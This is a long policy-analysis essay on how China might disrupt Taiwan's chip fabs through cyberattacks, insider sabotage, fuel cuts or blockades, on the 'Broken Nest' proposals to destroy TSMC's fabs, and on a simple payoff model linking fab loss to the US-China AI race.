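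The intrusions continued in 2026. In November, 台灣大紀元's *9駭客組織鎖定台灣 半導體、政府系統成攻擊目標* (2026) reported that nine hacker groups were running 18 active campaigns against Taiwan, and that Chinese hackers were behind nearly half of the activity. The figures come from Cyfirma, a security company with an interest in making the danger look large. Its founder warned about the theft of chip designs and intrusions into the supply chain. AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reported that Taiwan also detected AI-assisted attacks from overseas in July, but these hit government agencies, which dealt with them successfully.

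The energy sector shows stronger signs of planned disruption. Taiwan's National Security Bureau, an intelligence agency, counted ten times as many Chinese cyberattacks on the sector in 2025 as in 2024. The Taipei Times reports that hackers probed energy companies' industrial control systems and planted malware. LexisNexis quotes the bureau as accusing China of trying to "disrupt or paralyse" government and society. The bureau also found that cyberattacks intensified during 23 of China's 40 military patrols near the island in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *China Launched 2.6M Daily Cyberattacks on Taiwan in 2025*.

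The bureau saw the attacks on chip and defence suppliers differently, as attempts to steal technology and intelligence (Paganini, 2026, *China-linked groups intensify attacks on Taiwan’s critical infrastructure, NSB warns*). China routinely denies hacking, and the bureau has its own reasons to stress the threat. Its total of 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day presumably includes many automated probes that failed. But if the bureau had wanted to alarm people, it would have said that China was preparing to shut down TSMC, so its view that the hackers wanted chip secrets is fairly credible.

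Hackers who break into a company's network to steal technology could later use the same access to do damage. But they would then probably lose that access, and China would lose a source of technology it badly wants. Beijing therefore has a reason to leave the fabs running as long as it cares more about learning from TSMC than about depriving American labs of chips.

### People on the inside

An employee may already have the access that a hacker would need to gain. In July 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager, surnamed Chen, for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents about manufacturing processes and materials. They are seeking seven years in prison. Liu reports in *Ex-TSMC worker indicted for alleged trade secret theft* that Chen allegedly wanted to show Chinese investors his expertise. He and a Hong Kong passport holder named Ding Xiaohu were planning a company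 in China that would analyse chip materials and recruit Taiwanese engineers. Investigators came across the plan while examining whether Ding ran a spy network in Taiwan, but Ding died before they finished.

If the allegations are true, someone suspected of spying for China had a partner in TSMC's management who could access some of its most closely guarded documents. But the case is about theft, and the alleged business plan would have made no sense for someone who wanted to wreck a fab. TSMC also caught Chen. Domino Theory's *Taiwan issues first national security indictment for TSMC leak to China* reports that the company noticed irregular use of its storage system and recovered the documents before he could share them.

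Other recent cases also involved money or careers. The Taipei Times reported in August 2025 that prosecutors had charged a former TSMC engineer and two current employees with stealing secrets. The former engineer, who had moved to the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese chip equipment maker, later received a ten-year sentence. A year after those charges, prosecutors indicted a former senior engineer at Nanya, a Taiwanese memory company. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026) reports that the engineer allegedly filmed company secrets to get a well-paid job in China.

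Insiders in the server business have allegedly also helped China obtain American technology. PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* reports that 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, while another 56 never left Taiwan. The defendants include an Nvidia manager who prosecutors say authorised the release of the GPUs. Someone in such a position could perhaps sabotage a single American customer by delaying or misdirecting its order. But servers of this type normally hold eight GPUs, so losing all 130 servers would deprive a buyer of only about 1,000 GPUs, and the largest American labs have the equivalent of more than a million.

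Recruiting an engineer to damage a fab would probably be harder than recruiting one to copy documents. A saboteur would endanger colleagues and still be in Taiwan while the police worked out who had been near the machines, without the new career in China that a thief can hope for. The damage might also be modest, as it was with the contaminated photoresist of 2019. The sabotage could pass as an accident until an arrest, but if investigators then traced the orders to Beijing, few people in Taiwan would see it as a quarrel between China and an American AI lab.

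### Why a power cut reaches everyone

Taipower, the state electricity company, estimates that Taiwan's chip industry will use about 52 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2026, or 17.7 percent of the island's total. It expects the share to reach 24 percent in 2030 and 30 percent in 2035, according to 香港中通社's *台當局估2030年半導體產業用電佔比近25%* (2026). TSMC alone uses about 9 percent, according to Saleem's *TSMC Consumes 9% Of Taiwan's Electricity* (2026). More than four-fifths of the island's electricity goes to homes, hospitals and other businesses, through the same grid that supplies the fabs.

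A power cut may hurt households more than the fabs. In March 2022, a mistake at the Hsinta power station in southern Taiwan cut off about 5.5 million households, while TSMC reported only a brief voltage dip at some of its plants. A dip can spoil wafers, but it does not keep a fab closed for long. Taiwan also has some spare generating capacity. Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan says 2025 power supply stayed ample as demand eased*, reports that the reserve never fell below 6 percent in 2025 and was above 10 percent on 342 days.

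If hackers caused a blackout, people might at first take it for another mistake like the one at Hsinta. The blackout would probably be brief, though. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Engineers restored it within about six hours, and Ukraine blamed Russia within days.

A fuel shortage could last much longer. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel, and natural gas generates nearly half of its electricity. At normal rates of use, the island's stored gas would last about 11 days and its coal more than a month. If gas tankers stopped arriving, Taipower would have to start rationing well before the eleventh day to make the stock last.

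The government could choose to keep the fabs running. Even without gas, Taiwan's other power stations could generate nearly three times as much electricity as the chip industry uses, at least until the coal ran low. But any elected government would find it very hard to supply TSMC while homes had no power and hospitals relied on generators. Either way, China would have to inflict hardship on 23 million people before it could be confident of stopping the fabs, so it could not plausibly claim that its target was American AI.

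Saleem describes a proposed law that would force TSMC to generate its own electricity. This might eventually make it possible to cut a fab's power without blacking out nearby homes. But TSMC's generators would probably also depend on imported gas, so they would do little to protect it from a long interruption of fuel supplies.

### Stopping only the AI chips

A blockade can last as long as China is willing to enforce it. A full blockade would keep out food as well as the fuel, chemicals and parts that the fabs need. It would also deprive Chinese factories of Taiwanese chips. Governments have long treated blockades as acts of war, so passing one off as AI sabotage would be about as hard as passing off a missile strike that way.

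China could instead stop only AI chips and servers bound for the United States, which would be its most selective option. Phone processors would still reach Chinese factories, food and fuel would still reach Taiwan, and no one would need to be killed. Beijing could name the American project it objected to and release the goods once the project stopped. It could also describe the measure as an export control.

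A selective blockade that stopped chip exports would delay the chips without destroying them. If it lasted six months and TSMC kept its fabs running, half a year's production would be waiting in Taiwan when it ended, and American companies could start installing it within days. If the fabs had shut down for those six months, the chips would not have been made. China could therefore offer to release the chips as part of a bargain, but it would have to keep up the blockade for years to do lasting harm to American AI.

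A Chinese blockade that stopped only AI chips bound for American buyers would be difficult to enforce. The chips usually leave Taiwan by air, and one cargo aircraft can carry tens of thousands of them. Many go first to a server plant in Mexico or another country outside the United States, so the destination on a crate may not reveal the final buyer. Smugglers have evaded restrictions on sending servers to China by routing them through Indonesia, and American buyers could use similar routes. China would soon have to stop AI chips bound for nearly everywhere.

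Much air freight travels in the holds of passenger aircraft, so Chinese inspections would delay ordinary travellers too. If a pilot refused to land in China for an inspection, Beijing would have to let the aircraft go or threaten to shoot it down. If the United States sent military aircraft to collect the chips, China could enforce inspections only by confronting American forces. China could begin stopping chip shipments without violence, but it could continue only if airlines obeyed or it was prepared to use force.

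Even a blockade that stopped only AI chips would raise the question of who governs Taiwan, because governments decide what may leave their ports and airports, and China would be making that decision for Taiwan. If Taipei let Chinese officials inspect its exports for GPUs, it would have little basis for refusing if they later wanted to look for weapons or search passengers. Taiwan would therefore resist even if it cared little about the chips themselves.

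Sacks suggests how Washington might respond to inspections in general. He regards diverting Taiwan-bound ships to Chinese ports or claiming control of Taiwan's airspace as a clear escalation of China's pressure. His proposed responses, including more naval patrols and closer security ties with China's rivals in the South China Sea, are well short of war. But he was not writing about a measure meant to deprive American companies of chips, which the United States would have a much more direct interest in stopping.

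*Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023), a paper from Rice University's Baker Institute, describes a scenario set in 2027 in which China holds months of live-fire exercises around Taiwan and orders incoming ships and aircraft to stop in China for inspection. Xi personally assures Taiwanese chipmakers' main suppliers and customers that chip shipments will keep moving, as will coal and gas for the power stations that supply the fabs. Food and fuel run short elsewhere on the island. SMIC and China's state chip fund then offer to buy 51 percent of TSMC, whose market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion, and Beijing promises to protect Taiwan's sea and air traffic if Taipei accepts.

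Collins and Erickson consider this scenario unlikely, and parts of it would be hard to carry out. The power stations that supply the fabs also supply homes, so China could not easily fuel only the fabs. TSMC's engineers might also refuse to work properly for a Chinese owner. Still, Beijing might prefer to let chip exports continue, since if it could control Taiwan's trade well enough to stop shipments of American AI chips, it could also try to take over TSMC. Collins and Erickson suggest that it might even keep selling to American companies, so that those companies would lobby Washington to accept the takeover.

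Both plans rely on Chinese officials deciding what may enter or leave Taiwan. They could block GPUs one week and allow them the next, and Taiwan would have lost control of its trade either way. China would also find it hard to keep the pressure selective. Collins and Erickson note that commercial shippers tend to avoid an area once missiles are fired, as they did during China's exercises around Taiwan in August 2022. If insurers and airlines reacted the same way to forced inspections, China could lose the Taiwanese chips it had meant to exempt.

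### Are deniable acts always too weak?

Acts that China could easily deny tend to be too weak or too brief to change the AI race, because they have to look like ordinary accidents, which chip companies prepare for and usually recover from quickly. The best counterexample is a serious fire like the one at Renesas, because a deliberate fire might look much the same from outside. If such a fire closed a plant with a tenth of TSMC's advanced output for four months, the company would lose about 12 days' worth of that output. That loss would be much worse than the one from the 2018 virus, but still far too small to change the race.

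China would have to do this several times, and repeated fires would soon look suspicious. TSMC had 19 advanced fabs and packaging plants operating in Taiwan in July 2026. If each had a 2 percent chance of a serious accidental fire in any year, the chance of at least one such fire a year would be roughly one in three. The chance of exactly two in a given month would be about one in 2,000, and the chance of exactly three would be about one in 200,000. The 2 percent is a guess, but investigators would not need an exact figure to suspect sabotage after the third fire.

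A slow campaign that caused one serious accident every year or two might never be recognized as sabotage, and American companies would lose some chips. But TSMC is adding capacity much faster than such a campaign could remove it. Deniable sabotage might matter more if an American lab needed one particular shipment within weeks, since even a short delay could then help a rival. The saboteur would need very good intelligence about the lab's plans, however, and the lab could probably rent or borrow other chips.

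The table compares these acts with missile strikes on several fabs.

| Act | Could it cut deliveries for long enough? | Could it pass as something other than an attack on Taiwan? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking a fab | Probably not; days in the 2018 accident, perhaps months if machines broke | At first, as an accident or a crime |
| Sabotage by an insider | Probably not; weeks or months at one plant | Until an arrest led back to China |
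| Cutting electricity by hacking | No; probably hours or days | At first, as a fault in the grid |
| Cutting off fuel | Yes, if China kept it up for long enough | No; households would suffer at least as much as the fabs |
| Stopping only AI chips and servers bound for America | Only while China could enforce it; the backlog would ship afterwards | Partly, as a trade measure, but not in Taipei |
| Inspecting all traffic but letting chips through | No; it would spare the chips on purpose | No; it would aim at control of Taiwan |
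| Full blockade | Yes, while it lasted | No |
| Missile strikes on several fabs | Yes, probably for years | No |

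## Broken nest: the proposals to destroy the fabs

Taiwan or the United States, as well as China, might destroy Taiwan's fabs in a war. Since 2021 several Americans have suggested that Taiwan or the United States should do so if China invades. Some hope the threat would deter an invasion, while others mainly want to keep the fabs out of Chinese hands if China invades anyway.

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), the best-known of these proposals, appeared in the US Army War College's quarterly journal in November 2021. It proposed a set of threats meant to make Taiwan not worth conquering, and the main one was to destroy TSMC's factories. Jared McKinney teaches at the US Air Force's university, and Peter Harris is a political scientist at Colorado State University.

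### A conquest not worth having

The title "Broken Nest" comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest. Taiwan is the nest, and it benefits both China and the United States as long as it stays intact. McKinney and Harris wanted Chinese leaders to expect that even a successful invasion would leave them worse off than the present stand-off.

This is deterrence by punishment, the threat that an attacker will lose more than it gains. The United States had long relied on denial in the Taiwan Strait, the threat that an attack will fail. McKinney and Harris thought this threat was weakening because China could probably take the island even if American forces intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy connections had told them that China's goal was to complete an invasion in 14 hours, and that it expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. In *Broken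 Nest*, a War College podcast about the article, Cliff (2022) disagreed that China could already conquer Taiwan, though he relied on an analysis he had published in 2015.

In 2021 TSMC was China's most important chip supplier. According to McKinney and Harris, China made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020. If the fabs were destroyed, Chinese high-tech companies would run short of chips during a war and for years afterwards. McKinney and Harris expected China's leaders to fear such a shortage, because the Communist Party bases much of its claim to rule on economic growth and order at home.

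Washington and Taipei would plan the destruction together, but Taiwan would carry it out. McKinney and Harris thought Beijing had to be certain it would happen, and they suggested a mechanism that would trigger automatically once an invasion was confirmed. In a podcast that December, McKinney called for a device that would automatically destroy the equipment in the fabs. He and Harris did not say who would confirm the invasion, or whether a blockade or the seizure of a small outlying island would count. Those details matter because a false alarm could destroy Taiwan's main industry.

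The United States and its allies would also offer refuge to Taiwan's chip engineers and prepare to evacuate them. McKinney thought the industry could eventually replace its machines, but only if it still had the people who knew how to run them.

The rest of the package had little to do with TSMC. Taiwan would buy weapons for stopping a landing, such as sea mines and truck-mounted missiles, and prepare for a long guerrilla resistance. It would also announce plans to fire missiles at chip factories on the mainland, including SMIC's in Shanghai. The United States would prepare sanctions with its allies, and it might signal that an attack on Taiwan would free Japan, South Korea and Australia to build nuclear weapons. McKinney and Harris did not think any of these threats would be enough alone.

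McKinney and Harris also wanted to make peace more acceptable to Beijing. Washington would state that it had no plans to support Taiwan's independence, so that Chinese leaders would not think holding back meant losing the island for good. In 1975 Mao Zedong had told Henry Kissinger that he would not want Taiwan back yet because it was "not wantable", and they hoped to make it "unwantable" again.

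"Broken Nest" cites Sweden as a historical precedent. During the Second World War, Sweden threatened to wreck its iron ore mines if Germany invaded, and Germany never did. But Sweden also sold Germany ore for most of the war, so Germany had a steady supply that it would risk by invading. China has had less to gain from holding back since American export controls cut it off from TSMC's best AI chips.

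McKinney and Harris believed their plan avoided threatening a great-power war because the United States would not have to promise to fight. Beijing might doubt that an American president would risk nuclear war over Taiwan, but it could more easily believe threats of sanctions and ruined fabs. The plan depended on Washington doing nothing that China would regard as an act of war. They admitted that China might attack American forces first if it considered the United States a participant. It might well do so if Taiwan were firing missiles at Shanghai under a plan drawn up with the Americans. They also accepted that China could probably conquer Taiwan if the threats failed to deter it.

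### Who would act, and for what purpose

A threat to destroy the fabs can deter an invasion only if Beijing knows about it and believes it beforehand. A plan to deny China the fabs after an invasion can stay secret, and nobody has to carry it out until Taiwan is clearly losing. A government could therefore reject the broken nest as a deterrent and still want a denial plan in case Taiwan is about to be defeated.

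Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon official in Trump's first term, seems to have mainly wanted to deny China the fabs. Data Center Dynamics' *Trump's Undersecretary of Defense for Policy repeatedly said TSMC fabs should be destroyed if China invades Taiwan* quotes his social media posts from 2023 and 2024. He called it "insane" to let China take TSMC untouched, and described disabling or destroying the company as "table stakes" if China was taking over the island. He also argued that Taiwan alone should not decide, because TSMC was "far too important for the rest of us".

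Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in the same administration, spoke of the fabs' destruction as something that would happen. In Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades* (2023), he said that the United States and its allies were "never going to let those factories fall into Chinese hands". He thought China could control the world economy if it had them. He compared the decision to Britain's 1940 attack on the fleet of France, which had been its ally until surrendering to Germany. The attack killed more than 1,000 French sailors. O'Brien did not say that a plan existed. When the interviewer asked whether the fabs would be gone, he said only that he couldn't imagine they would be intact.

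Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, described the American variant as a deterrent. According to The Washington Times (2023), he told a conference on 2 May 2023 that "one of the interesting ideas out there" was to tell China that the United States would blow up TSMC if it invaded. Taiwan News left out that phrase and quoted him as saying that the United States should do this. A clip spread on Chinese social media. Moulton complained in Focus Taiwan's *Remarks about blowing up TSMC 'selectively clipped'* (2023) that the Chinese Communist Party had edited it. FTV News (2023) reported that he had stressed at the event that he was not promoting the idea. He probably should not be counted as a supporter, although many later accounts treat him as one.

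If the United States destroyed the fabs, it would lose much of what McKinney and Harris had hoped to gain. American forces would be bombing an island that Chinese troops occupied or were about to occupy, which would almost certainly risk a fight with China. If they acted before Taiwan had lost, they would also be attacking a partner. Hioe (2023) calls such an attack an act of war that Taiwan's military would resist.

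A third possibility is to disable the chipmaking machines without destroying anything. *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) recounts a Bloomberg report from May 2024 that ASML could shut down its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines remotely and that the Dutch government had practised using this ability. Taiwan's new technology minister then implied that the command could reach machines in Taiwan over the internet. If the shutdown worked, TSMC could no longer make 5 nm, 3 nm or 2 nm chips there, which would stop production of almost all its AI chips. Fabs that make older chips without these machines could continue while their supplies lasted.

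The command would still have to reach the machines. Fifteen fibre-optic cables connect Taiwan to the internet, and Taiwan suspects Chinese ships of cutting both cables to its Matsu islands in 2023. McKinney warns that China might cut the main cables before an invasion, and he thinks the satellite service Taiwan was acquiring would be too easy to jam. ASML could in principle set the machines to lock themselves if they lost contact for too long, but then an earthquake or an ordinary cable fault might stop the fabs in peacetime.

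| Who acts | Method | Main aim | Could production resume if the invasion failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Demolition, possibly automatic | Deterring an invasion | Not for years |
| United States | Bombing or sabotage | Denying China the fabs | Not for years |
| ASML, with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments | Remote shutdown of lithography machines | Both | Probably, if the fighting had spared the fabs |

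### Would losing the fabs change Beijing's mind?

China's Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles policy towards the island, answered the article on its website on 23 December 2021. It said that China's pursuit of reunification was "definitely not for TSMC", according to *Taiwan should destroy TSMC if China invades, US Army paper says*. Many American and Taiwanese critics agree with Beijing on this. *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, which Sacks wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in May 2023, points out that China wanted Taiwan long before the island had a chip industry and would want it just as much if it were poor and agrarian. *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, by Patrick Mendis and Hon-Min Yau in the National Interest, adds that China used force in the Taiwan Strait in the 1950s, when there were no fabs to capture.

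McKinney replies that a country's reason for wanting something can differ from its reason for holding back. China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years without invading, which he attributes to the losses an invasion would bring. If Chinese leaders expected to capture working fabs, an invasion would look more attractive, even if chips were not their main reason for it. This is a good answer to the claim that chips can't matter at all, but how much they matter is harder to tell.

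There is some evidence that people in China have thought about capturing TSMC. In *Deterrence Gap*, McKinney and Harris (2024) quote Chen Wenling, chief economist of a think tank under China's state planning agency, who said in 2022 that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. They also quote Chen Feng, a well-known commentator, who saw Taiwan's chip industry as a springboard for China's economy. Neither speaks for the leadership. The government censored Chen Wenling's remark, perhaps because officials disagreed with it or because they did not want foreigners to hear it.

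Eric Chan of the US Air Force made a stronger objection in the War College journal in 2022. As Cliff summarises it, Chan accepted that Beijing weighs costs but argued that losing the fabs would add little to the cost of a war. Cliff agreed. China sold more than $600 billion of goods a year to the United States and Japan alone, and would probably lose that trade if it fought them. Chan also doubted that the prospect of guerrilla resistance would deter a government with decades of experience crushing popular opposition.

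Bloomberg Economics' estimate of what a war with the United States would cost China supports Chan's point about the first year, because it already assumes severe disruption to chip supplies. Fabs that lacked foreign parts or stood in the middle of a battle would make very few chips anyway. Deliberately destroying them would mainly hurt China later, by preventing it from restarting them after the fighting. A government prepared to accept the first year's losses might not give much weight to this later harm.

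Cliff also doubts that anyone outside China can calculate how much harm to China would deter an invasion. People and goods already move fairly freely across the strait, so he thinks formal unification would bring China few material benefits. He sees its value to Xi Jinping or a successor as almost entirely symbolic, and a leader who feared losing Taiwan forever might accept almost any harm to prevent that. But he still thinks the broken nest could help, because anything that makes an invasion more harmful to China helps to deter it, as long as the United States keeps the ability to defeat one.

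### Would Taiwan do it?

A threat to destroy one's own property is hard to believe. Suppose Chinese ships were approaching Taiwan and the Taiwanese government still thought it might win. Blowing up the fabs would certainly destroy the island's most valuable industry, and it would be too late to deter the invasion. The government might keep both Taiwan and the fabs if it waited. Beijing could guess that any Taiwanese government would wait, and might hope to capture the fabs before that government changed its mind.

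Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, conclude that the threat has limited credibility. They note that Taiwan's president called for a "calm and confident" Taiwan in her 2023 National Day address, which gives little sign that Taiwan would be willing to wreck its economy at the start of a war. They also think China cares so much about Taiwan that it might invade even if it believed the threat. The only remaining reason to destroy the fabs would then be to keep China from using them.

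Taiwanese officials have strengthened these doubts. When lawmakers asked in October 2022 about plans to disable the fabs, Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, said there were none. In May 2023, in response to Moulton's remarks, Defence Minister Chiu Kuo-cheng said that the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility. He was answering a question about an American attack, so he did not strictly rule out Taiwan destroying the fabs itself. But together the two statements would have given Beijing little reason to expect demolition.

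McKinney and Harris proposed the automatic device to take the decision away from a government that might hesitate. But a government that did not want to destroy the fabs would probably not install the device, and if it did, it could switch the device off when the invasion began. TSMC would also have to accept demolition equipment in buildings where its staff work around the clock. Announcing the device might convince Beijing that the threat was real, but it would also alarm customers.

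Taiwan might make the threat more believable by promising to act only when defeat was close. By then it would have much less to save, and China would still face the same punishment if it won. But Chinese troops might reach the fabs first, or nobody in Taipei might still be able to give the order. Remote shutdown is also more credible because the Dutch government would not be giving up its own country's main industry, and the machines might work again if Taiwan survived.

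Mendis and Yau make the more basic objection that deterrence normally threatens what the enemy owns, and that a state threatening its own property looks desperate. They also argue that Taiwan needs chips to make missiles during a war, but this objection is fairly weak because the Taiwanese military could stockpile them. McKinney and Harris answered the charge of desperation by arguing that refusing even to consider economic self-harm would signal that Taiwan was unwilling to take risks to defend itself.

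### Would captured fabs work?

Chen Ming-tong told the lawmakers that if China got hold of the golden hen, "it won't be able to lay golden eggs". Sacks makes the same argument in more detail in the Council on Foreign Relations article. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, make machines that every advanced fab needs. If Washington barred them from supporting TSMC under Chinese rule, the fabs could not maintain their equipment, let alone keep up with competitors. Sacks therefore thinks the United States could make the fabs useless to China without explosives.

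McKinney thinks this is too optimistic. He thinks Chinese engineers could eventually keep the machines running well enough, given that SMIC surprised many people by making 7 nm chips on older lithography equipment. *Deterrence Gap* cites a 2019 report that about a tenth of Taiwan's expert chip workers had already moved to China, and suggests that Beijing could bribe or coerce many more after a conquest. McKinney and Harris also doubt that other countries would keep up an embargo for years if they could buy badly needed chips from the occupied fabs.

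Both sides may be right about different periods. An occupied 3 nm fab would probably lose most of its output within weeks or months of an embargo. But China would own the world's largest collection of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and its engineers could take some apart to learn how to build their own. McKinney and Harris expected China to need until the end of the 2020s or longer to reproduce that technology unaided. Captured machines might shorten that time, but China would still lack the suppliers that make their mirrors and lasers.

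Even if captured fabs would fail, that does not settle whether a threat to destroy them would deter an invasion. Chinese leaders would have to expect the failure before they invaded, and a leader who overestimated Chinese engineers might still hope to get the fabs working. McKinney complains that assurances about the hen and its eggs almost invite China to take TSMC. But the surer Beijing is that captured fabs would be worthless, the less a plan to blow them up adds to deterrence.

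Destroying the fabs would also remove any chance of rescuing them. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official who shared the stage with Moulton, objected that losing TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney found this strange, since an invasion would already have done enormous damage, and he thought her reasoning implied buying chips from occupied Taiwan afterwards. She might equally have been thinking of a war that Taiwan survived, in which case intact fabs would be very valuable.

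### The effect on Taiwan's public

Chinese propagandists soon used the article. *China-origin disinformation campaign stoke Taiwan fears over microchips* (Robbins, 2023) describes how Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, collected 2,900 suspicious items from Chinese sources, starting in December 2021. Many were about TSMC. One message was that the United States would blow up the company. By April 2022, another was that Washington was "hollowing out" TSMC by moving it to America. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party did badly in local elections that November, but Robbins notes that this may have had nothing to do with chips.

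Chinese officials joined the criticism. In March 2023 Qin Gang, then foreign minister, asked why the United States talked of peace while secretly drawing up a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". President Tsai later gave O'Brien an award, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the award showed that Tsai's party had been selling Taiwan away.

Sacks fears that such talk could weaken Taiwan's will to resist, because people may not fight for a country that its main partner plans to wreck. Yadav and Reason add that if Washington advised Taipei to destroy the fabs during an invasion, Taipei might conclude that little American help was coming. Either effect would be serious, since Taiwan's readiness to fight probably deters China more than the prospect of losing the fabs does.

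McKinney criticizes the campaign for omitting that the fabs would be destroyed after a Chinese invasion, and for presenting a Taiwanese decision as an American one. He is right about his own proposal, but O'Brien had said that the United States and its allies would not let China have the fabs, and Colby had denied that the decision was Taiwan's alone. Chinese propagandists did not have to invent the idea that the United States might decide to destroy the fabs, even if they exaggerated how close it was to official policy.

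### What McKinney changed

McKinney did not retract the idea when he returned to the subject in December 2024. He still wanted Beijing to be certain that it would never gain working fabs by invading, and he still thought Taiwan should make the decision, rather than Washington acting alone. He welcomed remote shutdown as a modified version of the original proposal.

The main change was in the method. In 2021 he and Harris had called for destroying TSMC's facilities, perhaps with an automatic device. Now he preferred a "soft kill" of the lithography machines, which could disable them all at nearly the same time and avoid an accidental demolition. He also thought the involvement of ASML and the Dutch government made the threat more believable. A soft kill deals with some of the worst problems of the automatic device, but it gives up some of the certainty he wanted, because Chinese engineers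 might one day get a disabled machine working again.

He also put more weight on what China would fail to gain. The threat in the 2021 article was mostly to cut off chips that China was buying. *Deterrence Gap* (January 2024) argued that American export controls were already cutting off the most advanced of these chips, so there would soon be little left to threaten. McKinney and Harris would have preferred to keep China dependent on Taiwan's chips for as long as possible. In December McKinney wrote that each new control in peacetime reduces the shock to China in a war. If China then failed to develop its own chips, it would have more reason to seize the fabs, which made it more important to convince Beijing that it could not use them.

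McKinney thought that the new version, remote shutdown, strengthened deterrence "on the margin" and that its effect would be hard to measure. He was less cautious in saying that Taiwan and ASML appeared to have adopted the idea. The Bloomberg report and the minister's hint are evidence that shutdown may be possible, but not that anyone has promised to use it.

### Official positions in 2025 and 2026

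No American administration has publicly adopted any version of the broken nest. Robbins cites a Bloomberg report from October 2022 that officials were considering worst cases, including an evacuation of Taiwanese chip engineers, but that destroying TSMC was "not something under consideration". Colby, who supports the American variant, became the Pentagon's under secretary for policy in April 2025, which put him in a position to influence war plans. Nothing public suggests that he has turned his posts into policy. A secret plan to deny China the fabs is quite possible, since it could work without publicity.

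Washington has publicly pressed TSMC to build in the United States to reduce American dependence on the Taiwanese fabs. Depending on them less would limit the harm to America no matter who destroyed them.

Taiwan's government also presents its chip industry as something to protect and share with its partners. According to Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University, a reporter at a Chinese press conference in December 2025 asked about Taiwan's part in an American-led summit on chip supply. Taiwanese representatives had reportedly claimed a key role in a "global democratic semiconductor supply chain". The following month, according to Taiwan Security Monitor, another reporter said that President Lai Ching-te had told visitors from Arizona he wanted a tax agreement to help TSMC establish itself there for the long term. In 2022 Chen Ming-tong denied that there was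 a plan to demolish the fabs, and there is no public sign that Lai's government has adopted one.

The Taiwan Affairs Office answered in January 2026 that Lai would go as far as "destroying the roots of Taiwan's industry" to win foreign support for independence. It was accusing him of giving TSMC away to the Americans, not referring to the threat to blow up the fabs.

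## Whether the threat to destroy the fabs still deters

The broken nest strategy assumes that China would suffer from losing Taiwan's fabs. But China could gain from their loss if, as Thompson's warning assumes, American AI would fall back further than China's own. Beijing might then welcome the destruction that Taipei threatens.

McKinney took part of his idea from the Chinese novels that began with *The Three-Body Problem*. In them, Earth tries to deter an alien invasion by threatening to reveal the location of both worlds to a hostile universe, which would destroy both. Such a threat deters only if carrying it out would gravely harm both sides. A large enough Chinese gain in AI would undermine the threat, even if losing the fabs still hurt the rest of China's economy.

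Some writers have nearly joined the two arguments. McKinney and Harris argue that peacetime export controls leave China with less to lose in a war, and *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) extends this point to tariffs and to subsidies for American fabs. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* treats the AI race and the danger of war as one problem, and warns that American fabs might end up "making disruption tolerable".

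These writers focus mostly on how much China would lose. They don't work out how well the broken nest threat deters if China also gains from slower American AI. The comparison below is an original attempt to do so, using invented numbers. Neither McKinney nor Thompson has endorsed it.

### An invasion with an AI motive

Suppose taking Taiwan is worth 10 to Beijing (T) and the war would subtract 7 (W). Losing the fabs would subtract another 5 (L), and slower American AI would add some amount G. Doing nothing counts as zero.

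If Beijing doesn't care about American AI, G is 0. An invasion that captures the fabs then gives China 10 − 7 = +3, so it invades. If Taiwan destroys the fabs, China gets 10 − 7 − 5 = −2, so a believable threat to destroy them deters the invasion. If G is 4, the results rise to +7 with the fabs captured and +2 with them destroyed, so China gains either way and the threat no longer deters it.

G counts in both cases because the United States would lose its supply whether China seized the fabs or Taiwan blew them up. *Preventing war in East Asia* (2025), from the European Union's security research institute (EUISS), predicts that either an invasion or a blockade would bring Taiwan's chip industry to a standstill. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop AI much more than China's. Even if China got captured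 fabs working, it could refuse to sell to American companies. It would presumably sell only if it valued the sales more than the delay to American AI.

The threat subtracts 5 from China's result whatever G is, but the AI motive raises that result before the subtraction. With these numbers, the threat stops working once G exceeds 2, which is less than the 5 China would lose with the fabs. An AI motive far too weak to justify destroying the fabs for its own sake could therefore still defeat the broken nest strategy. This fits the danger Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe, in which AI adds to an already strong desire for unification.

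With different numbers, an AI motive can make the threat more useful. If the war's harm to China is 12, an invasion without an AI motive is worth −2 even with the fabs intact, so the threat isn't needed. If G then rises to 4, an invasion is worth +2 if it captures the fabs and −3 if it loses them, so only the threat keeps China from invading. In general, the threat matters when T − W + G is above zero but below L. An AI motive can move China's calculation into or out of that range.

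The threat also fails if L is small. Chan argues that losing the fabs would add little to what China would already lose in a war, which would make L perhaps 2 rather than 5. An invasion would then leave China at +1 even if G were 0. Domino Theory similarly writes that "a seized TSMC is a destroyed TSMC". If Chinese leaders already believe this, they expect to lose the fabs in any invasion, so a promise to blow them up changes very little.

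### A strike without an invasion

If China destroyed the fabs without invading, it would gain G, lose L, and lose a further R through retaliation, for a net payoff of G − L − R. Taiwan's threat to destroy the fabs does not affect this payoff, because China would already have destroyed them.

| What China does | G = 0 | G = 4 | G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invades and captures the fabs | +3 | +7 | +11 |
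| Invades, and Taiwan destroys the fabs | −2 | +2 | +6 |
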